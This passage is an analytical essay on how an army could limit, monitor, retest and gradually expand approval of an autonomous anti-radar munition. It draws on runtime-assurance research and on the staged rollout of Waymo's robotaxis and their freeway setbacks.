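Defenders of tested weapons can accept most of the objections so far and reply that an army can limit its approval of the radar-hunting munition to conditions in which the munition did well. These conditions make up its *operating envelope*. The army can also fit a device that stops the munition when something goes wrong, test it again whenever engineers change its software, and learn from its mistakes.

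### Turning test results into limits

Officials can calculate some of the limits from the tests. Suppose they will accept a 2% chance that a launch ends in an attack on a truck. As before, N trucks rejected without an error support a false-acceptance rate of at most about 3/N. Among m trucks, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance is then at most about 3m/N. Setting this equal to 0.02 gives the largest number of trucks the envelope can allow:

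m = 0.02 × N / 3

| Trucks rejected in tests without an error | Trucks allowed in the search area |
|---|---|
| 300 | 2 |
| 3,000 | 20 |
| 30,000 | 200 |

The limits on area and time follow from the number of trucks. If an area of 10 square kilometres holds 5 trucks when the search begins, and a road brings in another 30 an hour, the munition could meet 20 trucks in half an hour, so the search has to end by then.

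Testers can find other limits by experiment. For example, they can lower the munition's viewing angle step by step until it starts to make more mistakes, then set the limit somewhat above that angle. Surroundings are harder to limit because types of ground, such as gravel and vineyards, don't fall on a scale. The officials can only permit the types the testers tried. They can also restrict the target type to purpose-built radar vehicles, to rule out attacks on radars hidden in vans.

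Someone then has to decide whether current conditions fall within the operating limits. Suppose a staff officer's reconnaissance picture, now ten minutes old, shows 14 trucks and, at the edge of a field, a row of tarpaulins that could be covering haystacks or market stalls. She has to decide whether this is still "open country", estimate how many more trucks will arrive, and decide whether to launch. These are situational judgments, made about a whole area before the attack instead of about one vehicle during it.

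She has more time and a wider view than an operator watching a video feed, but her judgment goes out of date. At 30 trucks an hour, five have arrived since the picture was taken, and more will arrive the longer the search lasts. An army could use software to count the trucks and classify the ground, but it would then have to test that software too.

### A simple monitor beside a complex network

The munition can check some limits itself. A *runtime monitor* is a simple component that watches a complex system in use and stops or limits it. Engineers have worked on a design of this kind, called Simplex, since the 1990s. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), a standard written mainly for unmanned aircraft, sets out the parts. In the munition, they would work as follows:

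1. The complex function proposes an action. Here it is the recognition network and the software that steers towards whatever the network accepts.
2. An input manager checks the sensor data. It throws out impossible values, such as a compass reading of 400°, and compares sensors with one another.
3. The safety monitor compares the munition's position, speed and other measurements with limits that the designers have set.
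4. While the munition is within the limits, a switch lets the proposed action through. Otherwise, the switch hands control to a recovery function, which might make the munition climb and fly home.
5. The monitor can give control back once the complex function behaves acceptably again.

Engineers have to verify every part except the complex function, to a standard that depends on the hazard. They can do this because the other parts are simple.

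The monitor has to act before the munition reaches a limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial from the US Air Force's research laboratory, gives the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour towards a wall two feet away. The car has not hit the wall yet, but it can no longer brake in time. A car travelling at speed v with a braking deceleration of a is safe only if it is at least v²/(2a) from the wall.

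The monitor has to turn the munition before it reaches the edge of its permitted area. If the munition flies straight at the edge at 50 metres per second and turns with a 45° bank, its turning radius is 50²/9.8, or about 255 metres. It would stray that far outside if the monitor waited until it reached the edge. A one-second delay adds 50 metres and a possible position error adds 30, so the turn has to start about 335 metres from the edge.

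This proof holds whatever the network does, so, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, engineers do not have to repeat the monitor's verification when they change the complex function. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) also checked the backup controller's commands at runtime, instead of verifying the controller beforehand. In their case study, neural networks flew groups of F-16s and occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the checks prevented every collision.

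A collision, however, is easy to define from the aircraft's positions. ASTM requires designers to identify where the monitor can detect misbehaviour and where a recovery function can correct it. The system protects against a hazard only where both are possible. ASTM also warns designers not to use a monitor to make up for a badly designed complex function. The table applies this to the munition.

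| Question | What the monitor would need | Can a simple monitor answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Is the munition inside its area? | Its position and a map | Yes, if jamming has not corrupted the position |
| Has its time run out? | A clock | Yes |
| Can it still break off its dive? | Its speed and height | Yes |
| Is the recognition score high enough? | The network's output | Yes, but the score itself may be wrong |
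| Are there people near the radar? | A second recognition system | Only as well as that system recognises people |
| Does the truck carry civilians? | Knowledge of who is under the tarpaulin | No |

A monitor designed to detect people would need its own network and would no longer be simple. It might still prevent some deaths if its mistakes differed from the first network's. But its designers would have to test it as thoroughly as the network it monitored, and they would be just as uncertain about how it would perform in snow and unfamiliar places.

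Earlier monitors for driverless cars mostly checked whether a car would hit something or leave the road, according to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026). The paper's framework also checks whether a command would still let the car reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted regions and stay within its remaining budget. Such checks could help the munition obey a no-strike zone around a hospital, but only if someone had marked the hospital on the map.

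The recovery function also has to be available when the monitor triggers it. Once the munition has dived too low to pull out, it cannot break off the attack, even if its camera then clearly shows a bus.

### Declining when unsure

Designers can also let the network abstain when its confidence score falls below a threshold, as in the strict setting described earlier. Researchers call this *selective classification*. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) explains how to evaluate it using *coverage*, the share of inputs the network answers, and accuracy, the share of those answers that are right. Raising the threshold usually increases accuracy and always reduces coverage or leaves it unchanged.

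A network may have to decline many inputs to reach a low error rate. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) cites a 2017 experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, in which a network got its error rate down to 2% by answering only 60% of the time. Even then, an answer counted as correct if the right label was among its five best guesses. Networks have improved so much since 2017 that the 40% it declined doesn't indicate how many inputs a modern system would decline. A more lasting problem, which the same paper reports from 2022 research, is that confidence scores can be unreliable even for the inputs a network answers. The Air Force program that General Simpson described was mostly wrong but 90% confident, so it would have passed most thresholds.

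Another approach is to detect unfamiliar inputs, regardless of how confident the network is. The detector uses the network's internal representations to measure how far a new image is from the training images. It raises an alarm if the distance is unusually large, and the munition would then not attack.

*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) reports a test of this on radar pictures of military vehicles. The researchers trained 50 instances of a network on simulated pictures and looked closely at four. They set the alarm to go off for about 1% of familiar pictures, and it went off for 1.0% to 1.7% of the augmented training set. On the original simulated pictures, which covered a somewhat wider range of viewing angles, it went off for about 45% to 94%, depending on the network and the detector's setting. With two of the networks, it went off for 18% to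 30% of real radar pictures.

Yet the 50 networks, on average, classified both the original simulated pictures and the real ones very well. Many of the alarms must therefore have concerned vehicles that a typical network would have classified correctly. The pictures did differ from the training set, so the alarms were not exactly false, but they were a poor guide to whether a network had misclassified a vehicle. An army would also get a very different munition depending on which of several apparently similar networks it installed.

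Suppose that the munition's detector makes it decline 30% of the radar vehicles it would otherwise have accepted, but also prevents half of its mistakes about trucks. In the search model used earlier, with 200 trucks in the square, the results are as follows:

| Munition | Attacks the radar vehicle | Attacks a truck | Attacks nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the detector | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| With the detector | 63% | 6% | 30% |

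The truck drivers are safer, but the radar survives more than a third of the time, and its crew may then shoot down the commander's aircraft. Sending a second munition may not help much, because it would carry a copy of the same network, which would probably reject the same vehicle.

Users may switch off or loosen a monitor that intervenes unnecessarily. While developing Auto GCAS, engineers asked pilots to fly at the ground and pull up when they became uncomfortable, and used the results to decide how late the system should act. Hobbs and colleagues report one pilot's view that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. A commander whose munitions keep turning back from good targets will want to lower the threshold, and during a war she may have strong reasons to. The certificate should therefore cover the threshold as well as the network, so that she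 cannot change the threshold without a new approval.

### Testing again after an update

After a change, engineers repeat old tests to check that nothing has stopped working, a practice called *regression testing*. In ordinary software, they can often work out which parts a change affects and concentrate on those. Retraining a neural network, however, can alter millions of parameters at once. A munition retrained to find radars in delivery vans may no longer reject trucks with ladders, and nobody can rule this out by reading the code.

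As a precaution, engineers can keep every recording from earlier test flights, run both the old and the new network on them, and have people check each object on which the two networks disagree. This might take one night of computing and a few days of checking, and it would probably catch the ladders. But the recordings contain none of the enemy's new disguises. And if engineers keep adjusting the network until it passes on the same recordings, a pass eventually shows little except that they have fitted the network to those recordings.

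Frequent updates also give bad versions more chances to pass. A version with an error rate right at the limit has a 5% chance of passing the usual test. If engineers submit such a version every fortnight for a year, and test each on fresh trucks, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95^26 ≈ 74%

The American directive requires new tests after a change, but there may not be time for them during a war. In Ukraine, drone makers and the Russian units that jam their drones have adapted to each other's changes within weeks. Suppose an enemy changes its disguises every six weeks, engineers need two weeks to retrain the munition, and testers need three weeks to check it. The approved version would be up to date for one week in six. Skipping the tests would raise that to four weeks, but nobody would know the retrained munition's error rate.

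A long delay also endangers troops, who go on facing radars that the old munition can't find. One compromise is to release the new version quickly but with a smaller envelope. A test on 300 trucks takes a tenth as long as the full test and, by the earlier formula, supports searches of areas with at most two trucks. The commander could use the new version over almost empty ground within days and wait for the full test before using it anywhere busier. The monitor would still enforce her limits on area and time, since its proof does not depend on the network.

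### How a robotaxi company widens its limits

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, has expanded in roughly this way. In a new city, its cars first drive themselves with a specialist on board, then carry employees with nobody at the wheel, and finally carry the public. Waymo let people on a waiting list ride in Houston from February 2026 and opened the service to everyone there in August. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) also approves where the cars may go. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025) reports that the DMV had approved nearly all of Southern California, where Waymo had mainly operated within Los Angeles.

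By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas, more than five times as far as in the study mentioned earlier. Waymo compares their crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
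| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |

By these figures, Waymo's cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, regardless of fault, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo made this comparison itself, and it depends on estimates of how many human crashes go unreported. It also groups deaths with serious injuries, so it does not show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Still, the gap is far too large to be due to chance, and outsiders can check the company's crashes against federal reports.

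There was much less evidence at first. Waymo (2023) counted two collisions serious enough to report to the police in its first million driverless miles. That count alone is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 per million miles. Waymo (2025) left Atlanta out of the comparison because it had driven too few miles there to draw useful conclusions. It has since driven 8.6 million miles in the city and publishes separate figures for it. Expanding in stages thus provides evidence for the next stage while limiting the harm an undiscovered fault can do.

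The operator can also tighten the operating limits quickly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded section of road. The company tightened its weather restrictions the same day and updated all 3,791 affected cars, as Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports. It could act that quickly because it owns the whole fleet, knows where each car is and can reach it by radio.

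### When the fix does not hold

Waymo's experience on freeways is less reassuring. The company had aimed to drive on them since 2009 but did not offer rides there until November 2025. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quotes one of Waymo's chief executives saying that on freeways "the edge cases are different". Waymo's engineers mentioned construction and police activity.

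After several Waymo cars drove into closed construction zones in the spring of 2026, the company stopped its freeway service in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June to change their software. It returned to freeways in July. By November, three cars had entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic. On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that the company then stopped freeway service in its other American markets. Waymo said that the November construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

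Similarly, Waymo finished installing new software in November 2025 to make its cars stop for school buses. Federal regulators later opened an inquiry into whether the software had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after it was installed, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

Waymo's first fix failed even though the company has more data than any weapon maker is likely to collect, its engineers had anticipated the problem, and it had strong commercial reasons to solve it. Its excellent average safety record could not have revealed the weakness, partly because the human benchmark leaves out freeways. A rule to stay out of construction zones would not have been enough, because the cars were failing to recognise them. A munition approved only for places without snow would have the same problem if its software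 could not recognise snow.

The system as a whole worked in that the company and the regulator learned of the errors before anyone was hurt in the freeway incidents, and could take the cars off the freeways. They relied on people outside the company, such as passengers, police officers and construction workers, who had seen what happened and could report it.

### What an army would learn

An army could copy the stages. At first, an operator would approve every attack while the munition recorded what it would have done alone. The army would then let it attack unaided in nearly empty desert, and later in places with a few trucks. The recordings would be particularly valuable because every search would add evidence without putting anyone at extra risk. People could review the cases in which the operator and the munition disagreed.

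The army would learn much less from the later stages, because the munition destroys itself and jamming may stop it from sending back a last picture. The people who know that it hit a truck are on the enemy's side, and their report may look like propaganda even when it is true.

An army is also likely to confirm a smaller share of mistaken hits than of correct ones. A destroyed radar stops transmitting, which the army's receivers can detect, but a burning truck gives no such signal. Suppose 500 anti-radar munitions hit 450 radars and 50 trucks, and the army confirms half of the hits on radars but only a tenth of those on trucks. It would record 225 radars and 5 trucks, an error rate of about 2%, when the true rate is 10%.

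If munitions that do not attack can fly back, the army will have good recordings of those flights but poor recordings of attacks. Engineers could then easily tell when a munition should have attacked but could hardly tell when it should not have, so they would tend to lower its threshold for attacking.

American regulators require operators of driverless cars to report even minor crashes, and can investigate if they suspect gaps in the reports. California publishes a running count. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) gives 572 crashes involving autonomous vehicles in the state between 1 January and 19 November 2026, 536 of them involving Waymo. A raw count can mislead. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles had tripled in a year while the company's crash rate per mile was falling.

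An army knows how many munitions it launched, but not how many hit trucks. To find out, it could have the munition send a picture before each dive whenever the link works, fly a drone over a random sample of attack sites, and record every allegation that a strike hit civilians. Random sampling would correct the bias towards destroyed radars. If the army checked 50 of the 500 sites at random, it should expect to find about five trucks, or 10%, enough to see that 2% was probably too low.

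Somebody also needs the power to tighten the operating limits when such reports come in. A regulator that did not depend on Waymo's service ordered its cars off the freeways. In an army at war, the officer who receives the report about the trucks may work for the commander who wants the radars destroyed.
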